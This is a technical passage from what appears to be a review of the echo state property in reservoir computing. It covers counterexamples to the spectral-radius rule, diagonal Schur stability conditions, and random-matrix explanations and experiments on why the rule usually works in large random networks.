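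Choosing a lower spectral radius as a safety margin helps with some matrices. If one multiplies every weight in the example of Yildiz and colleagues by 0.96, the spectral radius falls to about 0.94 and both outer resting states disappear. But no margin is large enough for all matrices, as one can see from

W = [[3, −1], [9, −3]].

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0. Its square is the zero matrix, so a linear reservoir with these weights would lose all dependence on its starting state after two steps. With tanh units and zero input, a network started at (1, 1) moves to (0.964, 1.000), then to (0.956, 1.000), and settles at about (0.952, 1.000). A network started at zero stays at zero. Because the two states don't converge, the network lacks the echo state property even though its spectral radius is 0, the smallest possible value.

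A network with a single tanh unit always has the echo state property if its spectral radius is below one. Its only recurrent weight, w, is also its eigenvalue, and the slope of tanh(wx) never exceeds |w| in magnitude. If |w| is below one, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most |w|, whatever the input. Failure requires at least one other unit, whose feedback keeps the eigenvalues small but weakens when that unit saturates.

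### How the extra resting states appear

Yildiz and colleagues derived their two-unit example by tracking the network's resting states as the weights vary. A change in the number or stability of these states is called a bifurcation.

For two units, the trace and the determinant of W are enough to calculate the eigenvalues. The spectral radius is below one exactly when

|trace| − 1 < determinant < 1.

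On a plot of trace against determinant, these matrices fill a region called the stability triangle. The example has a trace of 1.1 and a determinant of 0.12, which puts it just inside the edge where the determinant equals the trace minus one and one eigenvalue is 1.

A point in the triangle does not determine the weights, however. The self-connection of unit 1 is set to zero, so the determinant is minus the product of the two weights between the units. Doubling one of these weights and halving the other leaves the trace, the determinant and both eigenvalues unchanged, but changes how early unit 1 saturates.

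The derivation starts with a spectral radius of exactly 1, a trace of 1.1 and a determinant of 0.1. If the weight from unit 2 to unit 1 is 2 and the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 is −0.05, zero is the only resting state. If those weights are 10 and −0.01, there are two more resting states, with unit 2 at about ±0.45. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so no test based on eigenvalues alone can distinguish them.

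The reason lies in the cubic terms of the tanh curves. For a small value x of unit 2, the linear terms cancel exactly on this edge, leaving two effects of order x³. The flattening of unit 2's own curve reduces its activity by x³/3. The flattening of unit 1's curve weakens the restraint on unit 2, which raises unit 2's activity by c w² x³/3, where c is the determinant and w is the weight from unit 2 to unit 1. The increase exceeds the reduction if w is greater than 1/√c, which is 3.16 when c is 0.1. As w passes this value, two new resting states appear, one on either side of zero. The paper calls this a degenerate bifurcation because the usual linear and cubic terms both vanish at the critical point.

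At this stage the spectral radius is still exactly 1. Strengthening the restraint from −0.01 to −0.012 raises the determinant to 0.12 and moves the matrix inside the triangle. The zero state becomes stable, and two new resting states split off from it, at about (0.69, 0.085) and its mirror image. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation. The two new states are saddle points, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others, and they lie on the borders of the narrow band that leads to zero. The outer resting states existed before the zero state became stable, and they shift only slightly, from about 0.45 to 0.438 in unit 2.

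The paper also reports numerical runs with similar failures along the opposite edge of the triangle, where the trace is negative and the network jumps between two states instead of resting. One such case follows from the main example. Reversing the sign of all its weights leaves the spectral radius at 0.977. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a state that used to map to itself now maps to its negative, and the network alternates forever between (0.9997, 0.438) and (−0.9997, −0.438).

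Jaeger's tuning by trial did not reveal such cases because, in large random networks, the zero state usually becomes unstable before any other lasting activity appears. In *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing* (2025), a random network of 1,000 leaky units without input has a stable zero state for every spectral radius below one. As the weights grow, that state loses its stability in a supercritical bifurcation, meaning that the new activity, here an oscillation, starts out small and appears only once zero is unstable. Someone who scales up such a network until activity no longer dies out will therefore find the true limit. In the two-unit example, the second pattern already exists while zero is stable, so a test that starts near zero misses it.

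### Larger networks and leaky units

The surviving activity need not be a resting state. Yildiz and colleagues found a four-unit network by numerical search, with the weights

W = [[0, 1.95, 3.3, 1.56], [0, −0.47, −1.38, 1.3], [0, 0, 0, 1.95], [0.23, 0.67, −1.13, 0]].

The network's weight matrix has eigenvalues 0.2546 ± 0.9201i and −0.4896 ± 0.5668i, so its spectral radius is 0.9547. Without any input, the network can settle into an oscillation that takes many steps to repeat. The plot of this oscillation omits the first 8,000 steps, so it does not show a transient that an ordinary washout would remove. The paper's phrase "arbitrary initial values" cannot include values very close to zero, because at this spectral radius states near zero converge to zero. A readout attached to such a reservoir would receive a persistent signal unrelated to the input. In the IBM search, most of the failing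 four-unit networks settled in a resting state or a cycle of two or four steps, and a minority looked chaotic.

From any failing network, one can build a larger one. Take a failing matrix W and add a second group of units whose own matrix R has a spectral radius below one. The new units may send signals to the old ones through any weights Q, but they receive none in return:

W̄ = [[W, Q], [0, R]].

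The eigenvalues of W̄ are those of W together with those of R, so the spectral radius stays below one. If the new units start at zero under zero input, they stay there because they receive no signal. The old units then behave as they did before, with the same extra resting states. Two badly chosen units are therefore enough to deprive a reservoir of 1,000 units of the echo state property, even if the other 998 would have it on their own.

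The failure doesn't require a block of exact zeros, which a random matrix will almost never contain. The outer resting states in the two-unit example attract nearby states, and resting states of this kind survive any sufficiently small change in the weights. Every matrix close enough to one of these constructed matrices therefore fails too, even without the zeros. So when weights are drawn from a continuous range, as in the IBM search, the probability of failure is above zero at every network size. It may still be extremely small, which is consistent with Jaeger's conjecture.

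For leaky units, which keep a share 1 − c of their old value, the rule applies to the matrix c W + (1 − c) I from Jaeger's 2001 proposition. Jaeger, Lukoševičius and colleagues called this matrix's spectral radius the "effective spectral radius" in *Optimization and Applications of Echo State Networks with Leaky Integrator Neurons*, and reported that keeping it below one had always been sufficient in practice. They relied on this to design a method that adjusts the spectral radius and the leak automatically during training. To stay within the rule, the method keeps the spectral radius ρ of the recurrent weights no larger than the leaking rate a, and they considered the echo state property "for all practical purposes guaranteed" under this limit. When a is 1, however, the units no longer leak and the limit becomes ρ ≤ 1, which the two-unit network above satisfies.

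Yildiz and colleagues gave a counterexample with genuinely leaky units as well. Each unit keeps 90% of its old value, and the weights are

W = [[−9, 100], [−0.12, 2]].

Multiplying these by 0.1 and adding 0.9 to the diagonal entries gives the matrix of the two-unit example, so the effective spectral radius is again 0.977. The resting states differ because leaky units rest wherever x = tanh(W x). They lie close to (1, 0.943) and (−1, −0.943), and both attract nearby states, so slow units do not prevent the failure.

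### From zero input to a range of inputs

All these examples use zero input, but they also matter for networks that process data. The echo state property must hold for every input sequence from the permitted range, so a single failure under zero input rules it out for every range that contains zero, whatever the input weights. Linsker and Grinstein used the same argument to justify testing their networks without input. In practice the range usually contains zero, because engineers often shift their data to have a mean of zero.

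The examples do not show whether a network has the echo state property when the range of permitted inputs excludes zero. Suppose that unit 2 in the main example receives a constant input inside its tanh of 0.05, which is small compared with the unit's own range. By calculation, the resting state with negative values and the one near zero both disappear. Every starting state then leads to about (1.00, 0.61), so the network forgets where it began. If the permitted inputs run from 0 to 0.05, the network still lacks the property because a long run of zeros remains possible, but it would work normally on data that stay near 0.05.

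The constructed examples also do not indicate how often a user will meet such a network, since Yildiz and colleagues chose the weights to produce the failure. The IBM search did measure a frequency, but only for networks of up to eight units, with one way of drawing the weights and one spectral radius. Yildiz and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper that under rather general conditions a spectral radius below one gives the echo state property "most of the time". They also objected to the habit of avoiding every spectral radius above one, which in their view left much of a reservoir's capacity unused.

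## 2006 to 2025: conditions on the weights that do guarantee the property

A condition that guarantees the echo state property must work for every mixture of saturated and responsive units. Jaeger's condition on the largest singular value does, but it usually leaves a reservoir with little memory. In *A tighter bound for the echo state property*, Buehner and Young (2006) proved that a less strict condition is also sufficient. They had control engineering in mind, where stability is required.

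### One weight for each unit

Their condition changes how one measures the distance between two reservoir states. Ordinary distance counts all units equally. Buehner and Young allow each unit i its own fixed positive weight D_i, which multiplies that unit's entry before one computes the length. If D is the diagonal matrix of these weights, W becomes D W D⁻¹, in which the connection from unit j to unit i has strength w_ij D_i / D_j. The network has the echo state property for every input if some choice of weights gives

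σ_max(D W D⁻¹) < 1.

With all weights equal to 1, this is Jaeger's condition. Reweighting leaves the eigenvalues of W unchanged, so the left side cannot fall below the spectral radius. The best choice of weights gives a value between the spectral radius and the largest singular value.

The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), from the first section, has a largest singular value of 4.06, so it does not meet Jaeger's condition. But if differences in unit 2 are multiplied by 8 when measuring distance, and those in unit 1 are left unchanged, the connection of strength 4 becomes 4/8 = 0.5. The self-connections stay the same, and the largest singular value falls to 0.81. The effect of the starting state on a tanh reservoir with this matrix therefore dies out under any input, although a single step can quadruple the ordinary distance between the states of two copies of the reservoir.

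The proof starts from the equation for the difference between two copies, d(n+1) = S(n) W d(n), where the diagonal matrix S(n) holds one damping factor between 0 and 1 for each unit. Let e(n) = D d(n) be the weighted difference. Then

e(n+1) = D S(n) W d(n) = S(n) D W d(n) = S(n) (D W D⁻¹) e(n).

The second equality swaps D and S(n). Two diagonal matrices always allow this, because each of them only multiplies every unit's entry by a number of its own. If σ_max(D W D⁻¹) is some Λ below one, the matrix in brackets shortens e(n) by at least that factor, and S(n) cannot lengthen the result. After h steps, the ordinary distance between the copies is at most

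2√N (D_max / D_min) Λ^h,

where D_max and D_min are the largest and smallest weights. The bound is the same for all inputs, as the corrected definition of the property requires.

Very unequal weights can reduce Λ, but they also increase the constant factor in the bound on the distance. In the example, weights of 1 and 8 guarantee a distance below 0.001 after 48 steps. Weights of 1 and 40 reduce Λ to 0.55 and guarantee the same distance after 20 steps.

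### Where the argument from the spectral radius breaks

If D could be any invertible matrix, the condition would be the popular rule that the spectral radius must be below one, since every such W contracts under some distance measure. But that measure may mix the units together, and then the swap in the proof is not allowed.

The two-unit matrix from the first section whose rows are both (1.2, −1.2) shows what goes wrong. Its spectral radius is 0. Measure the length of a difference (z₁, z₂) by

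√[(z₁ − z₂)² + 0.01 (z₁ + z₂)²],

which counts disagreement between the units heavily and their common level hardly at all. W turns every difference into one of the form (a, a), with no disagreement left, and by this measure it shortens every difference to at most 24% of its length. Now let unit 2 saturate, so that its damping factor is 0.1. The vector (1, 1), of length 0.2, becomes (1, 0.1), of length 0.91. One entry has shrunk, yet the vector is more than four times as long, because the damping has created disagreement. This outweighs the contraction by W, so differences can grow, as they did in the first section. With one weight per unit this can't happen, since shrinking an entry never increases a weighted sum of squares.

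Singh, Kumar and colleagues make this mistake in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025). They state as a theorem that the property holds if the spectral radius is below 1/L, where L is the largest factor by which the activation function can multiply a difference. For tanh and ordinary distance, L is 1. Their proof switches to a distance measure in which W contracts, but keeps the value of L for ordinary distance. In the measure above, L is at least 4.5.

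*Echo State Condition at the Critical Point* (Mayer, 2014) summarises Buehner and Young's condition as requiring a "full rank matrix D", omitting the word "diagonal". Without that word, the condition only requires a spectral radius below 1, which the counterexamples of 2006 and 2012 show does not guarantee the echo state property.

### Diagonal Schur stability

In their 2012 paper, Yildiz and colleagues connected Buehner and Young's condition to an older concept from matrix theory. A matrix W is diagonally Schur stable if there is a diagonal matrix P with positive entries for which

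WᵀPW − P is negative definite,

meaning that zᵀ(WᵀPW − P)z is negative for every nonzero vector z. If P may be any symmetric positive definite matrix, the condition is ordinary Schur stability, which is equivalent to a spectral radius below one.

The 2006 and 2012 conditions are equivalent. The inequality σ_max(D W D⁻¹) < 1 means that D W D⁻¹ shortens every nonzero vector. Writing such a vector as Dz gives ‖D W z‖ < ‖D z‖, and squaring both sides gives zᵀWᵀD²Wz < zᵀD²z, which is diagonal Schur stability with P = D². Conversely, given such a P, the square roots of its diagonal entries are the diagonal entries of D.

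The 2012 version is easier to test because its unknowns, the entries of P, appear only linearly. The test is therefore a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves efficiently. Yildiz and colleagues also pointed to existing MATLAB code for it.

Control engineers later derived a stronger guarantee from the same inequality. *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2023) proves that when two copies of a network receive slightly different inputs, the distance between their states stays below the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting states and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest difference between the inputs. However long a small sensor error lasts, it therefore causes only a limited error in the state.

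Their theorem also covers networks that mix linear and nonlinear units. The off-diagonal entries of P must then be zero in every nonlinear unit's row and column, but the block for the linear units can be full. If all units are linear, P is unrestricted and a spectral radius below one is enough. If all are nonlinear with slopes of at most 1, the theorem reduces to Buehner and Young's condition.

One can also use a measure that mixes the units, provided one checks it against every possible set of slopes. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (Singh and Raman, 2025) includes such a condition for leaky networks. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to check the cases where each slope is either 0 or 1, but a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ of these. Singh and Raman therefore refer to bounds from control theory that avoid checking every case, although these can reject networks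 that would pass the full check.

### Which matrices pass

For some kinds of matrix, a spectral radius below one does guarantee the property:

- Jaeger's original condition already covers symmetric matrices. As Linsker and Grinstein noted, a spectral radius below one is also enough for normal matrices, those that commute with their own transpose.
- Triangular matrices describe networks whose only loops are self-connections. Suitable weights make all other connections as weak as one likes, as in the example above.
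- Matrices without negative entries describe networks in which no unit inhibits another. There is no restraint that could fail when a unit saturates.

The last case extends to matrices with negative entries if one applies the test to |W|, the matrix of absolute values. Let r be the spectral radius of |W|, and suppose that r is below one. If all entries of |W| are positive, it has an eigenvector v for r whose entries are also positive. (If some entries are zero, one can first replace them with tiny positive numbers.) Suppose that the two copies differ by at most m v_i in each unit i. After one step, unit i differs by at most

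Σ_j |w_ij| m v_j = r m v_i,

because tanh cannot enlarge a difference. Every step therefore multiplies the bound by r, whatever the signs of the weights and whatever the input.

For two units, the complete test for diagonal Schur stability consists of three inequalities:

|det W| < 1, |w₁₁ + w₂₂| < 1 + det W, |w₁₁ − w₂₂| < 1 − det W.

The first two hold whenever the spectral radius is below one. All three failing matrices from the previous section satisfy them and violate the third:

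| Rows of W | Spectral radius | Difference between self-connections | 1 − det W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10), (−0.012, 1.1) | 0.977 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| (3.6136, −1.9339), (4.3328, −2.0476) | 0.99 | 5.66 | 0.02 |
| (3, −1), (9, −3) | 0 | 6 | 1 |

All three matrices also fail a quicker check. If W is diagonally Schur stable, so is the submatrix that connects any group of units to one another, and its spectral radius must therefore be below one. This condition matters because input can saturate all the other units, leaving the group to forget its earlier state on its own. For a single unit, the condition means that the self-connection must be below 1 in absolute value, and each of the three matrices has at least one that is not.

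This also explains why the test can reject a network that behaves well without input. If the rows of the first matrix in the table are changed to (0, 2) and (−0.06, 1.1), the eigenvalues stay the same, but by calculation zero is now the only resting state under zero input. With a constant input of 5 to unit 1 and 0.06 to unit 2, unit 1 saturates near 1, and its contribution of about −0.06 to unit 2 cancels that unit's input. Unit 2 is left with its self-connection of 1.1 and settles at about 0.50 or −0.50, depending on where it started. Zero input is therefore not always the hardest case when the spectral radius is below one.

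### What the guarantee costs

Yildiz and colleagues turned the result for |W| into a recipe. The user generates a random matrix with no negative entries, scales it to a spectral radius below one, and then reverses the signs of any number of weights. The resulting network has the echo state property for every input, and the recipe requires no special software.

In large dense reservoirs, however, scaling |W| to a spectral radius just below one leaves W with a much smaller one. Suppose that the N × N weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The spectral radius of W is then about s√N, because positive and negative weights largely cancel. The entries of |W| can't cancel, and they average about 0.8s, so each row adds up to about 0.8sN, which is roughly the spectral radius of |W|. The ratio of the two radii is 0.8√N, which is 8 for 100 units and 25 for 1,000,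 so the scaling leaves W with a spectral radius of about 0.125 or 0.04, respectively.

At 0.125, the trace of an input falls below a thousandth of its original size in about four steps. That memory is too short for Jaeger's melody network, for example.

The recipe is even stricter than Jaeger's condition, which it was meant to improve on. The largest singular value of a large Gaussian matrix is about twice its spectral radius, so Jaeger's condition allows a spectral radius of up to about 0.5. By this estimate, the recipe is stricter for networks of about seven or more units. It restricts sparse networks less, because the radius it allows depends on the number of connections per unit. For Jaeger's sine-wave network, with about five connections per unit, the recipe would allow a radius of about 0.44 and Jaeger's condition about 0.49.

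The full diagonal Schur stability condition can't be stricter than Jaeger's condition, since equal weights reduce it to Jaeger's. But its advantage for random matrices seems limited. Linsker and Grinstein screened their random networks by the best value of σ_max(D W D⁻¹), and about 90% of those with eight units exceeded the threshold of 1.2. Guaranteeing the property for these networks would require reducing the spectral radius from 0.99 to below about 0.83. In a large random reservoir all units are statistically alike, so weighting them unequally probably helps little.

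A user who wants both a guarantee and a long memory can choose a ring or a scaled orthogonal matrix. In a ring of 100 units, where each unit passes its state to the next with weight 0.95, the largest singular value and the spectral radius are both 0.95, so the guarantee doesn't require a smaller spectral radius. The same is true of 0.95 times a random orthogonal matrix, since orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths. Singh and colleagues include ring-shaped and orthogonal reservoirs among the standard designs in their benchmark.

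Skipping the recipe's sign changes also keeps the spectral radius near one, but this is of limited use. By the same kind of estimate, a dense random weight matrix for 100 units with no negative weights has one large eigenvalue, and all the others are at most about 8% of its size. The reservoir therefore retains one weighted average of its activity and loses everything else almost at once.

A leaky unit keeps a share 1 − c of its old value at each step. Each step then multiplies the weighted distance by at most (1 − c) + cΛ, which is below one whenever Λ is. So a weight matrix that passes the test for ordinary units also passes for leaky ones, at any leak rate c. With c = 0.1, even the 100-unit network with a spectral radius of 0.125 keeps roughly 90% of a small difference at each step. But all its patterns of activity fade at nearly the same rate, so the network mostly smooths its input.

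### A largest singular value of exactly one

All the conditions so far are strict inequalities. Mayer examined the boundary and proved, in work published in its final form in 2017, that a tanh reservoir still has the echo state property if the largest singular value of W is exactly one. W may then preserve the distance between two copies, but tanh always brings two different values closer together. This effect weakens as the copies converge near zero, so no fixed factor below one holds at every step. Mayer instead used a factor that depends on the current distance, and showed that the distance still tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on the input.

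That rate can be extremely slow. A single tanh unit with weight 1 and zero input obeys x(n+1) = tanh(x(n)), which is close to x − x³/3 for small x. After n steps its state is about √(3/(2n)), a power-law decay that is slower than any exponential. It takes roughly 1.5 million steps to fall below 0.001. A linear unit with weight 1 would never forget its initial state, so at this boundary, whether a unit forgets depends on the shape of its activation function. A constant nonzero input moves the tanh unit away from the steepest part of its curve and makes the forgetting exponential.

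The theorem applies to normal matrices with a spectral radius of exactly one, including symmetric ones, because their spectral radius equals their largest singular value. It does not extend to every matrix with that radius. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−0.01, 1.1), from the derivation of the 2012 counterexample, also has a spectral radius of 1, but a network with this matrix has two additional resting states, and its long-term state depends on its initial state.

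Mayer wanted to use slow forgetting as a form of memory. Tanh is a poor choice for this because its slope is 1 only at zero, so forgetting is slow only when the network is silent. The function 0.5x − 0.25 sin(2x) has a slope of 1 at infinitely many points. Mayer gave two copies of a one-unit network with this function different inputs once and identical inputs afterwards. The difference between the copies lasted far longer than 64 steps when the later inputs alternated in the expected way, but vanished within 64 steps when they were random and of the same size.

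### Other activation functions

The steepest slope of the activation function determines how large the weights may be. Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025), in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, show that the largest singular value must be below one for tanh and the rectifier max(0, z), whose steepest slopes are both 1, and below four for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose steepest slope is 1/4. One of their examples is a logistic reservoir with a largest singular value of 3.5, which has the echo state property even though its spectral radius is above one.

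The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so a logistic reservoir with weights W behaves like a tanh reservoir with weights W/4 and an added bias. The example therefore corresponds to a tanh reservoir with a largest singular value of 0.875, which meets the tanh condition that this value be below 1. A user who scales a logistic reservoir to a spectral radius of 0.95 out of habit gets the memory of a tanh reservoir with a radius of at most about 0.24.

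These limits are correct, but the same paper overstates what the popular rule guarantees when it says that a spectral radius below one is popular "precisely because it enforces" the contraction needed for the echo state property. In another 2025 paper, Singh and Raman call the rule a special case of the condition on the largest singular value, but a largest singular value below one implies a spectral radius below one, not the reverse.

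*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* is more cautious in another passage, where it acknowledges that there is no general proof that scaling by the spectral radius guarantees the echo state property. It makes an exception for tanh reservoirs of n units whose spectral radius is below 1/√n. The matrix with rows (3, −1) and (9, −3) refutes this exception too, since its spectral radius is 0 and a tanh reservoir using it lacks the property.

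## 2012 to 2017: why the rule usually works in large random networks

Jaeger's reservoirs worked reliably in the range of scalings that his theorem left open, largely because their weights were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. Random matrix theory describes large matrices of this kind precisely. From 2012, several authors used it to explain why the popular rule usually works, while others tested the rule in large experiments.

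### A gap that does not close

Suppose the weights of an N × N matrix are independent draws with mean zero and finite standard deviation s. As N grows, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius s√N in the complex plane, a result called the circular law. This law still allows a few eigenvalues outside the disc, but Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada (2020), in *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix*, proved that the spectral radius approaches s√N for all such weights. The largest singular value approaches 2s√N if the average fourth power of the weights is also finite.

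These limits fit even Jaeger's 100-unit demonstration network. Each weight was ±0.4 with a probability of about 5% and otherwise zero, so s was about 0.089. The formulas predict a spectral radius of 0.89 and a largest singular value of 1.79, and the actual values were about 0.88 and 1.78.

For large matrices of this kind, Jaeger's guarantee therefore holds only up to a spectral radius of about 0.5, while his proof that the echo state property fails applies only above 1. Zhang, Miller and Wang (2012), in *Nonlinear System Modeling with Random Matrices*, calculated this gap for sparse and fully connected reservoirs with Gaussian or two-valued (Bernoulli) weights. Adding more units does not close the gap. A normal matrix has no such gap, so large random matrices are far from normal, as *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* (2019) points out.

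### What happens to a typical difference

The largest singular value describes the direction that W stretches most, but most differences between states do not point that way. Choose a difference d before drawing the weights. Entry i of W d is the sum of the products w_ij d_j, which has mean zero and variance s²‖d‖². The squared length of W d adds up N squared entries of this size, and their random variations largely cancel, so

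‖W d‖ ≈ s√N ‖d‖ ≈ ρ(W) ‖d‖.

One step therefore changes the length of a typical difference by a factor close to the spectral radius, and tanh can only shorten the result.

A large random matrix W can stretch a vector by up to about twice its spectral radius, but it multiplies the length of a typical vector by about the spectral radius itself. W turns the sphere of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. *Around the circular law* (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011) gives their distribution for large random matrices. If the spectral radius is 1, the singular values range from 0 to 2, with density √(4 − x²)/π, and their mean square is 1. A vector chosen without regard to W has components of similar size along all the singular directions, so W multiplies its length by about the root mean square of the singular values, not the maximum.

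At a spectral radius of 0.9, W lengthens vectors along about a third of the axes, the longest by a factor of 1.8. To grow, a difference has to lie mainly along these axes. Even then, it does not keep growing at that rate, because W generally turns the stretched vector towards axes that it stretches less. For a large linear reservoir, the greatest possible stretch over h steps is ρ^h √((h+1)^(h+1)/h^h). At a spectral radius of 0.9, this is about 1.9 after ten steps, whereas ten successive stretches by 1.8 would give 357. After twenty steps, every difference is shorter than it was at the start.

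The approximation for typical differences improves with network size. With Gaussian weights, the factor by which W scales a given difference varies between draws by about 1/√(2N) of its value, which is 7% for 100 units and 2% for 1,000. If s√N is 0.9, the probability that W lengthens a given difference is about 6% for 100 units and about one in two million for 1,000. But if s√N is 0.99, the probability is still about a third for 1,000 units, because the average shrinkage of 1% is smaller than the random variation.

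In sparse networks, the amount by which W lengthens or shortens a difference between two states varies more when the difference is confined to a few units. If two copies of Jaeger's 100-unit network differ in only one unit, and that unit has seven or more outgoing connections, W lengthens the difference. It also spreads the difference over the units at the other end of those connections, so the next step involves many more connections and is more likely to change the length by a typical amount.

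### From one pair of states to all pairs

Zhang, Miller and Wang turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Wainrib and Galtier (2014), in *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, restate the theorem as follows. If the spectral radius is below 1 − ε for some positive ε, then for any two states, the probability that one step moves them further apart decreases exponentially with the number of units. The proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many independent random numbers to stay close to its average.

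Zhang and colleagues concluded that the update is "contractive with high probability" even when the network meets only Jaeger's necessary condition. They thought this explained analytically why people in practice obtain echo states with a spectral radius below one.

Wainrib and Galtier objected that the theorem does not establish contraction for all pairs of states at once. It concerns how many random matrices would move a given pair of states apart, but a user needs to know whether one particular matrix contracts every pair. There are infinitely many pairs, so some pair may fail even if failure is very unlikely for each one.

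Their objection is correct, and the factor of two shows that the stronger claim is false. At a spectral radius of 0.9, a large random matrix almost certainly stretches some direction by a factor of about 1.8. If two copies of the reservoir start close to zero, separated along that direction, and receive no input, one step increases the distance between them by almost 80%, because tanh has a slope of almost 1 near zero. For any spectral radius clearly between 0.5 and 1, the probability that no pair moves apart is therefore close to zero in a large network.

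Such networks may still have the echo state property, because two copies can move apart for a few steps and converge later, as in the linear calculation above. The theorem explains why copies usually converge in practice, but it cannot rule out exceptional states that never converge.

The counterexamples from 2006 and 2012 depend on exceptional states of this kind. A resting state without input satisfies x = tanh(W x). Since tanh brings every nonzero number closer to zero, W must lengthen any nonzero resting state to keep it in place. Finding such a state requires knowing W, so a theorem about two states chosen before the matrix does not cover it.

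A similar problem arises after the first step, even for an ordinary pair. The new difference depends on W, so one cannot simply apply the theorem again as if the matrix were freshly drawn. Wainrib and Galtier handle repeated steps with a mean-field calculation, which describes the average behaviour of a very large network and treats the states of the units as independent of the weights. For units without leakage, each step then multiplies the squared distance between two nearby copies by

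σ² × (the average squared slope of the activation function),

where σ is the spectral radius in the limit of large N. The slope is never greater than 1, so small differences die out under every input if σ is below one. Input can only speed up this process.

Wainrib and Galtier regard this as further support for the practical rule. But the calculation covers only small disturbances, so a network could pass this test and still have several lasting patterns of activity, each of them stable. They also note that the rigorous proofs they know of for the mean-field equations require a small amount of noise in the reservoir. Together, the theorem and the calculation make Jaeger's conjecture about large random matrices more plausible but do not prove it.

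### Two experiments with different measurements

Caluwaerts, Wyffels and colleagues at Ghent University tested the rule in *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the Echo state property* (2013). They acknowledged that a spectral radius below one does not guarantee the property, and examined how much this mattered for large reservoirs. They ran many simulations of random networks with zero input and zero bias, and found that for spectral radii below one, larger networks were less likely to lack the property. They concluded that the spectral radius remained a valid indicator for the network sizes people use in practice.

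Their finding extends the trend in the IBM report, which covered networks of up to eight units. It would also be expected if exceptional states become harder to find, or rarer, as the number of units increases. Simulations cannot easily distinguish between these two explanations. Starting states drawn at random, without regard to W, are typical states, which theory predicts will converge. A second pattern of activity that attracts only a tiny share of starting states could go undetected even after a very large number of runs.

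Zero input is a reasonable choice for such a test because it is the hardest case in the mean-field calculation. It may not be the hardest case for an individual matrix, as a two-unit example in the previous section showed. The 2013 result is therefore good evidence that large random reservoirs usually come to rest without input, but weaker evidence that they forget their starting state under every input.

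Four years later, Basterrech (2017) reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, which studied only reservoirs that met Jaeger's necessary condition but not his sufficient one. The reservoirs were fully connected, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 and then scaled down. Basterrech tested ten reservoir sizes, ten scalings across the range between the two conditions and 30 random draws, for 3,000 runs per forecasting task. The sizes ranged from 20 to 1,000 units for one task and from 20 to 500 for the other four. Because the largest singular value of a large random matrix of this kind is about twice its spectral radius, the spectral radii of the larger reservoirs ran from about 0.5 to 1.

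The five tasks were a noisy sum of two sine waves and four standard chaotic systems. After training, each network forecast the series in closed-loop operation, and Basterrech recorded the error. The results varied considerably between tasks:

| Task | How accuracy depended on scaling and size |
|---|---|
| Mackey-Glass | Below 150 units, best near the lower end of the gap; no clear pattern in very large reservoirs |
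| Noisy sine waves | Unstable in very large reservoirs near the upper end |
| Lorenz | Little effect of scaling below 200 units; worst in large reservoirs with small scalings |
| Rössler | Scaling seemed to matter less than size |
| Hénon | Scaling seemed to matter less than size |

Basterrech judged that accuracy was best in almost all tasks near the lower end of the gap, close to the sufficient condition, which guarantees the echo state property. Earlier work had suggested that reservoirs predict best near the border of stability, so Basterrech inferred that this border lies closer to the sufficient condition than to the necessary one.

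The inference is weak because the experiment did not measure stability. Basterrech never started two copies of a reservoir in different states to see whether they converged. A second measure compared the distances between inputs with the distances between the resulting reservoir states, which also does not show whether the starting state matters. The border can be inferred from accuracy only if accuracy is always best there, but accuracy may be best at a small spectral radius because the task needs little memory. In the Hénon series, for example, each value depends only on the previous two. Jaeger's melody network needed a longer memory and therefore a larger spectral radius.

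The forecasts ran in closed loop, so a large error may also mean that the feedback loop is unstable, even if the reservoir forgets its starting state when driven by external input. The two experiments are compatible because a large random reservoir with a spectral radius of 0.95 may have the echo state property, as the Ghent results suggest, and still forecast a particular series less well than one with a radius of 0.6.

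### Reservoirs outside the theory

Some current reservoirs fit the assumptions closely. For instance, *Principled neuromorphic reservoir computing* compares reservoir designs, and it draws the weights of its conventional networks independently from a normal distribution before setting the spectral radius. The reasons for trusting the rule may not apply to other reservoirs, even those with the same spectral radius.

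In a small reservoir of ten Gaussian units, the length factor for a given difference varies by about 22%, so knowing that the spectral radius is 0.9 does little to predict the effect of one step. Wainrib and Galtier mention a finding that networks drawn with σ below one are most likely to be unstable at a particular size, so adding units may not steadily reduce the risk of instability. Users can remove part of this risk by measuring the spectral radius of the actual matrix and rescaling the matrix, instead of relying on the value expected for large N.

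The distribution of the weights matters too. If their variance is finite but their average fourth power is infinite, a few weights are extremely large. The spectral radius still approaches s√N, but the largest singular value no longer settles at twice that, because it is at least as large as the largest single weight. Bordenave and colleagues note that if the variance is also infinite, s√N is no longer the right scale even for the eigenvalues.

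Weights with a nonzero mean cause a different problem. *Circular law for non-central random matrices* (2007) shows that, under the usual scaling, their spectral radius grows without limit as the network gets larger, while most eigenvalues stay where they were. Scaling by the spectral radius then leaves little memory, as with the all-positive matrices in the previous section. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* uses random weights between 0 and 1, and brain networks weighted by connectivity measures from MRI scans, and describes stability as "guaranteed" for spectral radii below one. This is true of any network without negative weights, random or not, because no unit inhibits another. Reversing some of the signs and then scaling the matrix back up to its old spectral radius could remove that guarantee.

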